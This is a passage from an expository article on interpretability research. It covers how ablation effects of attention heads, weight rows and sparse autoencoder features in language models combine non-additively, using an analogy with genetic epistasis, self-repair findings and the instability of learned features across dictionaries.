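If f is affine, meaning a constant plus a multiple of z, the four terms cancel and the interaction is zero however different the prompts are. If f(z) = z², the interaction is 2mb. With m = 1 and b = 2 it is 4, and halving both changes reduces it to 1. More generally, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that in a transformer (the standard design for language models), the interaction is at most the product of the size of the component's change, the size of the bypass's change, and the greatest curvature of the later computation between the four runs. When they moved six heads of the name circuit gradually from their clean activity to their other activity, the interactions grew roughly in proportion to how far the heads had moved.

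Whether a study finds interactions at all can depend on the choice of comparison prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads of GPT-2 small by measured effect and again by pure effect. On a grammar task where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the rankings had a correlation of 0.996. On the name task, the correlation was 0.919 when the comparison prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it contained three unrelated names. Correlations were lower in larger models, down to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium on the name task and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on a task about choosing a later year.

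Using near-identical prompts does not solve the problem, however, because a smooth function is almost straight over a short enough distance, so a small change of prompt hides interactions that a larger one would reveal. It can also hide components. When the names are swapped, "a name occurs twice" is true of both prompts, and a ranking by measured effect leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, but with three unrelated names, one of those heads ranks second.

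### Interactions inside the circuit

Four heads show how much the measured and pure effects can differ. Labels give the layer number first and then the head number, so L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9.

| Head | Role | Pure effect | Interaction | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
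| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

The name mover L9H9 has the largest pure effect of all 144 heads. Restoring its clean activity in an otherwise uninformed model produces most of a normal lead, but removing that activity from the intact model reduces the lead by only 0.294, which ranks the head twelfth by measured effect. One of the other name movers has a negative measured effect, so the model does better without it. The measured effects of the three name movers add up to 0.2, while their pure effects add up to about 4.5. Someone who tested heads by removing them one at a time could easily conclude that the name movers hardly matter.

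L5H5 and L8H6 show the reverse. Each is important in the intact model but nearly useless alone, because information about which name to avoid has no effect unless later heads have access to the right names. Ranking by pure effect would therefore miss much of the circuit too. These effects are averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts, and for 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompts exceeds its average.

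Vaidyanathan and colleagues also removed heads in pairs, and for pairs their sign convention agrees with the damage formula. Each S-inhibition head uses information from the heads that find the repeated name, so losing one kind should make the other useless, as with the sweet pea's colour factors. All 36 pairs that combine the two kinds have negative interactions. The strongest, between L8H6 and L5H5, is −0.503.

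The backup heads fit their label less well. Wang and colleagues described four of the eight as closely resembling name movers. Three of those four (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0) have almost the same effect whether or not the name movers are present, with interactions of at most 0.02, so they are more like additional name movers than backups. This was possible because Wang and colleagues selected the heads with the strongest direct influence after the name movers were removed, without requiring that influence to have grown.

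Two heads that looked less like name movers change much more. When the name movers are removed, L10H2's effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 and L11H2's goes from -0.36 to 0.24. The biggest change is in L10H7, a negative name mover that nobody had classed as a backup. It normally lowers the lead by 1.25, but without the name movers it raises the lead by 0.27. That change of about 1.5 is larger than the changes in all eight supposed backups combined, so much of what had looked like backups taking over is L10H7 no longer lowering the lead.

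Whole groups of heads also interact. Replacing the activity of the circuit's 26 heads lowers the lead by 4.75, but replacing that of all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit add 1.44 to the lead while the circuit is working, but push the model towards the wrong name by about 1.08 when it is not. The same pattern appeared on 860 of the 1,000 pairs of prompts. A damaged model can therefore do worse than one with no working heads, so it is risky to infer a component's normal role from the behaviour of a model that has lost most of its other parts.

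Standard tests of circuit-finding methods may not expose interactions between components. Many of them use small transformers that researchers compile from a known program, so the right answer is known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 of these transformers and found no interaction in 99. The compiler gives each variable its own space in the running total, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so effects usually add. A method could score perfectly on such networks and still fail on one trained by gradient descent.

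### Two rows of weights in a DNA model

The most extreme pair comes from DNABERT-2, a model trained on genomes to fill in hidden stretches of DNA, much as some language models fill in missing words. In *Structure is not mechanism*, Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) studied ten rows of the model's weights, chosen for their unusually large activity. Each row computes one number in a layer's output. Removing one row raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by 0.0218, and removing another raised it by 0.0064. Removing both raised it by 2.0400.

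Tzanakakis and colleagues call the excess "epistasis" and compute it with the same formula that geneticists use:

2.0400 − 0.0218 − 0.0064 = 2.0118

The joint damage is about 72 times the sum of the separate damages. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the separate damages together would lower the probability the model typically assigns to the right answer by about 3%, while the joint damage would divide that probability by nearly eight.

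When the researchers only halved the strength of both rows, the interaction was 0.0528. If interactions were proportional to the product of the two changes, halving both rows would leave a quarter of the interaction from full removal, or about 0.5. The measured value is about a tenth of that, which suggests something closer to a threshold, where the model keeps working until both rows are nearly gone. Tzanakakis and colleagues warn that complete removal can make a network fail in a way unlike anything in its normal operation.

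They also tested whether interactions mattered across all ten rows. They removed various combinations of rows and fitted two models to the damage, one with a separate effect for each row and another that added a term for each of the 45 pairs. On held-out combinations with complete removal, separate effects explained 58% of the variation in damage and the pairwise model explained 79%. At half strength, the figures were 52% and 89%. The original pair had the largest interaction term at both strengths. Separate effects thus carried much of the information, even in a system chosen for its extreme parts, but they left out the interaction that would matter most to anyone removing the original pair.

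In one layer of SmolLM2-1.7B, an ordinary language model, some interactions are positive and others are negative. Removing a single row raises the loss by 698.9% for row 227, 287.2% for row 161 and 2.2% for row 749.

| Rows removed | Sum of separate increases | Actual increase | Interaction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227 and 161 | 986.1% | 866.6% | −119.5 |
| 227 and 749 | 701.1% | 772.9% | +71.8 |
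| 161 and 749 | 289.4% | 2.1% | −287.3 |

In the last and strangest pair, losing row 161 is catastrophic unless row 749, which seems almost useless, is lost too. Geneticists call such cases suppression, in which a second mutation rescues an organism from the effects of the first. Tzanakakis and colleagues suspected a programming error, but they got the same values when they repeated the measurements with separately written code. They do not explain the mechanism.

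The DNABERT-2 pair shows that two parts of a trained network can each look negligible yet be vital together, but a selected case like this can't show how often that happens. Tzanakakis and colleagues call their studies of multiple rows "single-model existence proofs". The ten rows were among the most active in the model, and a typical pair of rows may hardly interact. To find out, researchers would have to measure interactions on a stated scale in a survey like Costanzo and colleagues' map of yeast gene pairs, or at least in a random sample of pairs.

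### How general self-repair is

Interpretability researchers use the term *self-repair* for cases where later components make up for part of the damage from an ablation. It also occurs outside GPT-2 and in tasks other than completing sentences about names. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention layers from a model with 7 billion weights while it completed factual statements. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed much more to the answer, while the remaining attention layers hardly changed. Later layers of a different kind, which normally reduce the score of the leading answer, reduced it less.

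*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) looked for self-repair on ordinary text by removing one head at a time from models of several families and sizes. The study compared how much a head directly adds to the correct next word's logit with how much that logit falls when the head is removed. If a head directly adds 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed such a gap. The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied so much from word to word that Rushing and Nanda doubted it had a single explanation. In some cases the model did better without the head.

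Part of the repair happens without any other component changing. Before computing the logits, the model divides its running total by the total's size. Removing a head tends to make the total smaller, so the model divides what remains by a smaller number. Suppose the right word's logit is 10, the head directly supplies 0.5 of it, and removing the head scales up the rest by 2%. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair.

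Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of the rest is also less purposeful than the name suggests. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion weights as these judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. They moved those neurons in steps from their activity on a true statement to their activity on the matching false one, and tracked the contributions of later units. These contributions mostly changed in straight lines, whereas the contribution of a backup that switched on in an emergency would stay flat and then jump. Of 81 later units, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were *counterweights*, which oppose the main neurons in the intact model and oppose them less as the main neurons' signal fades.

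A made-up example shows how a counterweight can be mistaken for a backup. Suppose a main neuron adds 5 to the lead, and a later unit reads that neuron and subtracts 2, which leaves a lead of 3. Removing the main neuron brings the lead to 0, because the later unit has nothing left to subtract. The damage is 3 although the neuron was adding 5, so the network seems to have repaired 2. Removing only the later unit raises the lead to 5, a damage of −2. Removing both does a damage of 3. The interaction is 3 − 3 − (−2) = +2, which has the same sign as a backup pair's, although no component has taken over another's function and every step is linear. (The rule that interactions vanish in affine networks concerns a component and the routes around it, whereas this unit comes after the component.) Removing the second part alone distinguishes the two cases, since losing a counterweight improves the score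 and losing a backup does not.

The counterweight account fits the name circuit, where the largest response came from a negative name mover. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test there follow the straight-line rule, and all seven are counterweights. But they chose the units in their main experiment because they write words about truth and falsity, so the high share of counterweights may not hold elsewhere. They also studied only one task in the larger models.

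*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) splits the repair into its sources, again on the name task. After the researchers removed the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to the right name, the model made up 0.97 of the loss. Heads that suppress the leading answer supplied 0.32 of this by suppressing it less, all other heads and layers supplied 0.51, and the rescaling of the total supplied most of the rest. The 0.51 may also include weaker suppression by other components, since it counts any net change in them.

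Repair on this task also weakens as models grow. Gupta and colleagues compared six sizes of Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data in the same order, and removed enough heads in each to take away 0.5 of direct support for the right name. The smallest model, with 410 million weights, made up the whole loss, while the largest, with 12 billion, still lost 0.38. One reason is that the small model has more suppression to release, about 1.1 logits compared with 0.2 in the large one. The large model does have protective heads, and in a second test with a somewhat bigger loss, preventing them from adjusting raised the damage from 0.58 to 0.88. If other tasks follow the same trend, single ablations will understate a component's importance less in large models than in the small ones where researchers discovered the problem. So far the evidence comes from one task and from models much smaller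 than today's leading ones.

### Comparison with genetic compensation

The yeast gene pairs whose loss is deadly only in combination show that cells also cope with missing parts. But a cell has time to react, for instance by raising the activity of a related gene. A network's weights stay fixed during an ablation, and the computation passes through each layer once, so later heads apply the same arithmetic to an altered input. The nearest biological counterpart to a counterweight is feedback inhibition, in which a substance slows its own production. If one source fails, the level of the substance drops, the inhibition weakens and the remaining sources produce more.

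Backups in genomes and neural networks also arise differently, though a similar limit applies to both. Many genetic backups began as accidental duplicates of a gene. Natural selection is poor at preserving a duplicate that is useful only in emergencies, because losing it does no harm while the original works, so the duplicates that last usually have some use of their own. Training changes a weight only to the extent that doing so alters the loss, so a head that never affected any output would get no training signal to make it a good spare. Wang and colleagues likewise think that training is unlikely to favour perfectly redundant parts, and that redundancy is more likely to appear when researchers look at a narrow part of a model's behaviour. For example, a head that seems to do nothing on sentences about Mary and John may regularly affect the output on other text.

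*Dropout*, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network's activity at each step, rewards spare components directly because the network has to manage without the parts that are off. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout had produced GPT-2's backups. But the model that McGrath and colleagues studied showed self-repair despite being trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general cause, though it may strengthen the effect.

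Gupta and colleagues propose that suppression develops to correct an excessive lead for the right name. In the four smaller Pythia models, this lead rises above its final value in the middle layers and then falls. In the two largest, it peaks at the output, and these models also have less suppression to release. Across copies saved during training, the excess and the suppression broadly rose and fell together, which fits the proposal but doesn't prove it. Rushing and Nanda discuss a broader and more speculative possibility, that each layer refines the prediction it receives. Layers that do this routinely would also correct some of the errors an ablation introduces.

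Anyone with saved copies of a network from throughout its training can repeat the same double ablation on each copy and watch a backup develop, which geneticists can rarely do. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) did this for two heads that help resolve ambiguous words in a very small Pythia model. After 2,000 training steps, removing both heads did much more damage to the representations in their layer than removing either one alone. By the end of training, removing one particular head did nearly as much damage as removing both.

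## Whether learned features interact less than other units

Attention heads and rows of weights interact strongly in the most closely studied cases. Features might interact less, since feature dictionaries are meant to separate what heads and neurons mix together. In the most direct test so far, the effects of features within one layer were mostly additive, more so than those of random mixtures of the same features. But a dictionary trained from a different random start contains partly different features, and changing the dictionary can create or remove an interaction even though the network stays the same.

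### Why features add in the reconstruction but not in behaviour

A sparse autoencoder's decoder only adds features together, so removing feature 1 subtracts f₁v₁ (its strength times its direction) regardless of which other features are present. The same would be true of a dictionary of random directions.

Interactions arise in the later layers, which are nonlinear. Suppose features A and B each supply 1 unit of input to a later neuron, which outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1.5, or zero otherwise. With both features present, the output is 0.5. Removing A, B or both lowers it to 0, so the interaction is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5, as with the sweet pea's colour factors. If the later computation instead levels off once its input reaches 1, A and B become perfect backups for each other, with an interaction of +1. A and B can interact in these ways even if their directions are at right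 angles, because the same neuron can take input from both.

### Keeping and removing sixteen features

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how far the effects of features depart from a sum. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run a language model on a prompt, and use an existing dictionary to find the 16 most active features at one layer and one position in the text.
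2. Choose a random subset of the 16, keeping each feature with probability one half. Subtract the contributions fᵢvᵢ of the others from the model's activity. Leave everything else in place, including whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct.
3. Run the remaining layers and record a score, such as the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one.
4. Repeat this for 384 random subsets, fit a model of the scores to 256 of them, and test it on the other 128.

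The additive model has 17 coefficients, a constant and one effect per feature. The pairwise model adds a coefficient for each of the 120 pairs. Write g(S) for the score when the features in subset S remain, and a(S) for the fitted model's prediction. The *additivity residual* is

residual = average of (g(S) − a(S))² ÷ variance of g(S)

A residual of 0.05 for the additive model means that separate effects explain 95% of the variation in the score. With an ideal fit, the residual is a weighted sum of squared interactions, divided by the variance of the scores. Each group of two or more features contributes one term to the sum. To get that term, the group's interaction is averaged over all the backgrounds that the other features can form, squared, and multiplied by 1/16 for a pair, 1/64 for a triple, and so on. For two features that are both needed, like the sweet pea's colour factors, the interaction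 has size 1 and the variance is 3/16, so the residual is 1/3. This agrees with the sweet pea mechanism's additive share of 67% when each variant has a frequency of one half.

Ma and colleagues tested 57 combinations of model, layer and task, and the median residual of the additive model was above zero in all of them. In control runs with an affine score, where effects must add, the median residual was zero to 12 decimal places. But many of the residuals were small. In the main comparison, which covered six tasks and one fairly late layer in each of three models, the medians ranged from 0.015 to 0.082. The lowest was for Mistral-7B on the name task from the GPT-2 circuit.

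These residuals are far smaller than the one for the ten rows of weights in DNABERT-2, where the rows' separate effects left 42% of the variation unexplained when rows were removed completely. The comparison is loose because the researchers chose those rows for their extreme activity and measured a different score in a different kind of model.

Residuals were much larger in early layers, ranging from 0.11 to 0.32 at the earliest layers tested. Some were nearly as large as the sweet pea mechanism's residual. In GPT-2 small, the residual on a copying task fell from 0.298 at layer 4 to 0.013 at layer 10. This is partly because a change to a late layer passes through fewer nonlinear steps before it reaches the output. On the same task in Llama-3.1 8B, however, the residual rose from 0.20 to 0.26.

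To test whether learned features interact less than other units, Ma and colleagues compared them with another division of the same activity. They rotated the 16 contributions on each prompt into 16 random mixtures that span the same space and have the same sum, then kept and removed random subsets of the mixtures. Since the activity and the later layers were the same, any difference in the residual had to come from how the activity was divided.

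The learned features had the lower median residual in all 18 combinations of model and task. In Mistral-7B, the residual on subject-verb agreement was 0.0218 for features and 0.1196 for the mixtures. In other cases the gap was tiny. When the same model compared numbers, the residuals were 0.0646 for features and 0.0656 for the mixtures, and features had the lower residual on only 54% of the prompts.

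This is good evidence that dictionaries find better units than chance would. But random mixtures are a weak baseline, since nobody proposes them as units of explanation. The experiment did not test attention heads or single neurons, so it leaves open whether features interact less than the units they were meant to replace.

Adding pair terms improved predictions in all 18 combinations and raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual scores from 0.978 to 0.996. Replacing the 120 pair terms with 120 randomly chosen triple terms gave worse predictions, so the gain did not come merely from having more coefficients. On three of the tasks, at the latest layers tested, the pair terms accounted for 71 to 86% of what the additive model had missed. These results count against the version of the sceptical argument in which large groups of parts interact irregularly, at least for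 16 features at a time.

An important interaction can leave only a small residual. Suppose 14 of the 16 features each add 1 point to the score, while the other two back each other up, so that removing both lowers the score by 1 point but removing only one has no effect. The residual is then about 0.017, lower than all but one of the 18 medians. Yet anyone who removed features one at a time would conclude that neither of the two mattered.

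The design also limits how far the results extend. Ma and colleagues changed only one layer at one position and held everything else fixed, so they could not detect interactions with weaker features, other layers or activity outside the dictionary. Each feature was kept half the time, so a typical subset lacks about eight of the 16. A different sampling rate would give a different additive share, just as the additive share of genetic variance in a population depends on variant frequencies.

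The residual also depends on the number of features. In Gemma-3 1B, going from 6 to 20 features raised it from 0.046 to 0.087 on comparing numbers and from 0.021 to 0.032 on copying. It grew much more slowly than the number of feature pairs, which rose almost thirteenfold, from 15 to 190. But the added features were less active than the original 6, and a dictionary may use 64 or more features at once.

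### Combining steering directions

Effects added up much less well when Ma and colleagues inserted features that researchers use for steering. They took the 16 published directions for Llama-3.1 8B with the largest published positive correlations for MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They added 1,024 combinations of these directions and measured accuracy on 1,400 of the questions. The additive model left 64% of the variance unexplained, and the pairwise model left 39%. The additive model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.59 with actual accuracy, compared with 0.78 for the pairwise model's.

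Several things could explain why these results differ from the earlier residuals. The 16 directions belong to 16 different layers, so adding one changes the activity to which directions in later layers are added. The experiment also adds directions at fixed strengths, whether or not the prompt would have activated them. Finally, accuracy measures only whether an answer is right, so a small change in a logit doesn't affect it unless the model's choice changes. The experiment does not separate these causes, but it shows that the effects of individual directions are a poor guide to the effect of a combination.

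Adding pairwise interactions did not reliably help either. The pairwise model did worse than the additive one in 5 of the 14 subjects the questions covered. In law, its residual was 0.93, compared with 0.77 for the additive model, probably because it fit chance variation in a score based on only 100 questions.

### Putting interactions into the decoder

If a plain sum is too simple, one can build interactions into the dictionary itself. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, use the example of "Starbucks". A standard dictionary could represent the company with a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature, but the sum of the two would look the same as a text that merely mentions stars and coffee. Or it could give Starbucks an entry of its own, and then nothing in the dictionary would show how the concept relates to the other two. PolySAE keeps the ordinary encoder but adds products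 of feature strengths to the decoder:

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢvᵢ + λ₂ Σ fᵢfⱼvᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ fᵢfⱼfₖvᵢⱼₖ

The direction vᵢⱼ contributes only when features i and j are both active, so "star" and "coffee" together can add a direction that neither adds alone. Training sets λ₂ and λ₃, and setting both to zero recovers the standard autoencoder. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, too many to learn a separate direction for each. PolySAE therefore builds all the pair directions from a small shared set of patterns, typically 64. For GPT-2 small, this makes the autoencoder only about 3% larger.

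Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAE on four language models, using three types of sparse autoencoder. They tested how well the single most relevant feature could classify texts, for example by topic or language. The F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, rose by about 8 points on average. The strength of the learned interactions had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often two features were active at once, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of features in a standard dictionary, so the interactions reflect more than which features occur together. Another language model rated 70,000 of the stronger pairs and judged that 12% closely matched the compound concept one would expect from the two features.

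But the reconstruction error hardly changed. It was slightly higher than the standard dictionary's in seven of the twelve comparisons and lower in three. If activity contained many combinations that a sum could not capture, the extra terms should have reduced the error. The result suggests that the same activity can be described about equally well with more specialised features and no interactions, or with more general features that interact.

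The steering test is also limited evidence for interactions, because Koromilas and colleagues added only the two separate directions, without the interaction term. Adding PolySAE's "canada" and "oil" directions made GPT-2 output the name of the Keystone XL pipeline, while the corresponding directions from a standard dictionary produced the name of another pipeline. For 21 of 27 concepts, PolySAE's directions raised the rank of the intended word more than the standard ones did. The test shows that training with interaction terms produced better separate features.

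### Features that matter more together

Removing some features with related meanings together does more damage than the sum of removing each one alone. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) looked for features that were active mainly on text in one language. They removed the two most French-specific features from Gemma 2 2B by deleting the part of the model's activity along each feature's direction. In some layers, removing both raised the model's prediction error on French text by more than the sum of the two separate increases. On Spanish and Japanese text, the joint effect was about equal to the sum.

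A partial backup pair would produce this pattern, and it appears, as expected, in the language both features represent. The additive result for Japanese is not very informative, because removing French features barely affected Japanese.

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) describe a case involving three features in Qwen3-1.7B. Based on the texts that activated them most, the features were labelled philosophy of mind, an AI's disclaimers about itself, and wonder at the cosmos. The model could still write a recipe for tomato soup when the researchers steered it away from any one feature, but when they steered it away from all three at once, its recipes and instructions for changing a tyre became sentence templates filled with placeholder words.

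Three pushes together disturb a model more than one does, so the researchers compared the joint push with random pushes of matching total size. The placeholder pattern appeared in 7 of 72 texts after the joint push and in 6 of 2,400 after random ones, so the damage depended on the directions of the pushes as well as their size. The result also suggests that the features' labels were incomplete, since labels about philosophy and the cosmos don't explain why a soup recipe would depend on these features. However, the pushes were a harsher test than ablation, because they were large compared with the model's normal activity and were applied whether or not a feature was active.

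### Whether another dictionary would contain the same features

Learned features are harder to reproduce than genes, which two laboratories sequencing the same genome will find in the same places. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had a close match in the other dictionary. Only 30% of features were shared in dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% in smaller dictionaries for Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. When they compared nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

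Many unmatched features had sensible descriptions, so one dictionary can lack interpretable features that another contains. Larger dictionaries agreed less, which is evidence against dictionaries converging on one true list as they grow. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of the features a model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement in a larger experiment and explained some of the disagreement. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, they trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the seed. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. The stable features carried most of the information. Removing a random set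 of them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

Although few unstable features had individual matches, as a group they covered much the same part of the activity in every dictionary. Similarly, two maps can cover the same field even if one uses north and east as its axes and the other uses northeast and southeast. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data. When several true features lay in a shared plane, the dictionaries found the plane but divided it differently each time. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this explains every unstable feature.

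The amount of disagreement also depends on the type of autoencoder. With a penalty on the strength of active features, as in the formula given earlier, 81% of the features were stable and only 0.3% were unstable, but the reconstruction was worse. When the researchers trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, but automatically written descriptions of the features could still score well. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a similar result, in which dictionaries whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the feature.

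The features that matter most to a model's predictions can be unstable across dictionaries. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) ranked features by how much worse a model's predictions became when each was removed. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no match in another dictionary. In the most affected models, about 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen features would have had no match.

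Delisle and Tan traced this to *massive activations*, a few extremely large values that many language models produce. These values can make a single direction account for up to 99.9% of the variance in a layer's activity, and each dictionary rebuilds that direction from a different set of features. They removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features then had matches.

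This is consistent with the finding that stable features carry most of the information, because the troublesome features make up only about 1% of a dictionary. They hardly affect a comparison of large random groups, but they dominate a ranking of the most important features. A circuit built from the top of such a ranking could therefore consist mostly of features that arose by chance from the random seed. The correction also does not remove the rest of the disagreement, since the share of features with a match across the whole dictionary remained between 44 and 68%.

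### Splitting, absorption and missing activity

Dictionaries also divide concepts in ways that people would not. *Feature splitting*, which increases with dictionary size, replaces a general feature with several narrow ones. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a dictionary with separate features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the general category may be the one that affects the model's behaviour.

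*Feature absorption* occurs when a general feature fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. A feature for female names may be active on "Mary" and "Jane" but not on "Lily", because the dictionary has a separate feature for "Lily". If the Lily feature also carries the female-name direction, it can give the same reconstruction alone as the two features would together, and training favours having fewer active features. Someone who used the general feature to detect female names would miss "Lily" without realizing it.

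Splitting and absorption make it unclear what counts as finding the same feature twice. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) compare features by their direction, the inputs that activate them and their effect on the output. They prove that two features can have identical directions and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and always be active together. In their simplest model of splitting, a general feature divides into narrower ones that share its direction, each active on a different part of its inputs. If it splits into four equal parts, each part matches the original's direction perfectly but has an activation similarity of only 0.5. A laboratory comparing directions could therefore report that the feature recurred four times, while one comparing activations could report that it did not recur.

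Researchers are trying to prevent these problems during training. For instance, *C²R* (2026) penalizes spreading one concept across several features, and *Tree SAE* arranges general and specific features in a hierarchy.

Dictionaries miss some of a layer's activity, and the usual measure, the share of variance explained, can understate how much. Delisle and Tan report a dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance in a layer's activity. Nearly all of that variance lay along one dominant direction, and the dictionary failed to explain 33% of the rest. Across the models they tested, dictionaries left 12 to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Removing that direction before training the dictionary reduced the error by about a third in Qwen and by less than 5% in the other models.

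The activity a dictionary misses matters for interactions because it remains when researchers ablate features. If it contains a second copy of some information, the network can keep using that copy after every relevant feature in the dictionary is gone, and ablating any combination of features would not reveal the backup. Better reconstruction also does not guarantee that effects will add. When Ma and colleagues compared six dictionaries for one layer of Gemma-3 1B, reconstruction error was almost unrelated to how well the additive model predicted which changes would raise or lower the score.

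### How the choice of units creates and removes interactions

Suppose a network represents a concept with a strength of 2, and a later neuron detects the concept whenever the strength is above 0.5. If a dictionary has one feature for the concept, removing that feature switches the detector off, so a single test shows that the feature matters. If a different dictionary splits the concept into two features of strength 1, removing either one leaves a strength of 1, and the detector switches off only when both are removed. The two features look like perfect backups for each other, although the network still has one concept and one detector. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which studies the personas of language models, gives this as a reason to steer with features instead of ablating them, because ablating a feature understates its role when other features contribute to the same effect.

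Absorption can create something like Bateson's masking. Suppose being a female name adds 2 points to some score. In a dictionary with absorption, removing the female-name feature lowers the score by 2 points on "Mary" but doesn't change it on "Lily". The feature's effect depends on whether the Lily feature is active, so the Lily feature seems to mask the female-name feature. In a dictionary without absorption, the female-name feature is active on both names, and removing it lowers the score by 2 points each time.

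The features that rebuild a massive activation create interactions by cancelling each other out. Suppose a layer's activity is (10, 0), where the first number is the dominant direction, and the score falls by one point for each unit of error in the second number. One dictionary represents this activity with a single feature, (10, 0), and removing it does no damage to the score. Another uses two features, (5, 3) and (5, −3), which add up to (10, 0). Removing either one leaves an error of 3 in the second number and so does 3 points of damage, but removing both does none. The interaction is 0 − 3 − 3 = −6, and it comes entirely from the choice of dictionary.

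Something close to this happens in real models. Delisle and Tan tested four models, removing only the part of each top feature that lay outside the dominant direction. In all four, this did 88 to 100% of the damage that removing the whole feature had done.

Choosing larger units can also remove interactions. If "star" and "coffee" interact to produce "Starbucks", giving Starbucks its own feature turns the interaction into a separate effect. This works for any system if the units are large enough. For example, ten parts that are each either on or off have 1,024 possible states, however they interact. A dictionary with one entry per state would have exactly one active entry at a time, so there would be no interactions between active entries. But it would only be a list of possible states, and it would give no information about a state missing from the list.

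Some of the additivity that Ma and colleagues measured could come from this kind of trade. Training favours few active entries, which makes a dictionary more likely to give common combinations their own entries. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes evidence that this happens, since researchers can often approximate a single feature as a mixture of a few more basic ones. The comparison with random mixtures does not test this possibility, because it starts from features the dictionary has already learned. A more informative comparison would use dictionaries of several sizes for the same layer and check whether the larger ones have smaller residuals because they store more combinations.

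Geneticists can treat an interaction between two genes as a fact about the organism and the conditions of the experiment. Researchers studying an interaction between two features also need to check whether it still appears when they use a different dictionary. When dictionaries cover the same region of activity but divide it into different features, researchers can remove the whole region at once. This should do nearly the same damage whichever dictionary they started from, but they lose the separate features that made the dictionary readable.

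## Whether important interactions can be found without testing every combination

Researchers can find many of the important interactions in a neural network with thousands of runs instead of trillions, provided that the interactions are few, involve few parts and have some detectable effect in simpler tests. These conditions seem to hold fairly well for the words in a prompt. There is less evidence that they hold for a network's internal parts, and no method that skips combinations can rule out a damaging one that nobody has tried.

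### How many combinations there are

Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million pairs and 1.3 trillion triples. In 2024, Anthropic trained a dictionary of 34 million features on its Claude 3 Sonnet model. Those features form about 580 trillion pairs and 6.6 billion trillion triples.

A model has far fewer built-in components than dictionary features. Gong and colleagues removed each of the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B in turn, using 48 prompts, in a total of three minutes on one GPU. At that speed, removing every pair of heads would take about 26 hours, every triple about a year, and every group of four about 250 years. Testing every pair of features in the large dictionary would take more than three million years. For a model of this size, it is therefore already practical to test every pair of heads on one task, as the yeast map did for pairs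 of genes, but not every pair of features.

### Why pairs are hard to detect in people

Human geneticists have little power to detect an interaction between two variants, mainly because few people carry both. If two unrelated variants each occur in 5% of people, 0.25% have both, or 2,500 in a study of a million. To measure the interaction as precisely as the first variant's effect, geneticists need 1/(q(1 − q)) times as many people, where q is the fraction of people who carry the second variant. That is 4 times if q is one half, and 21 times if q is 5%.

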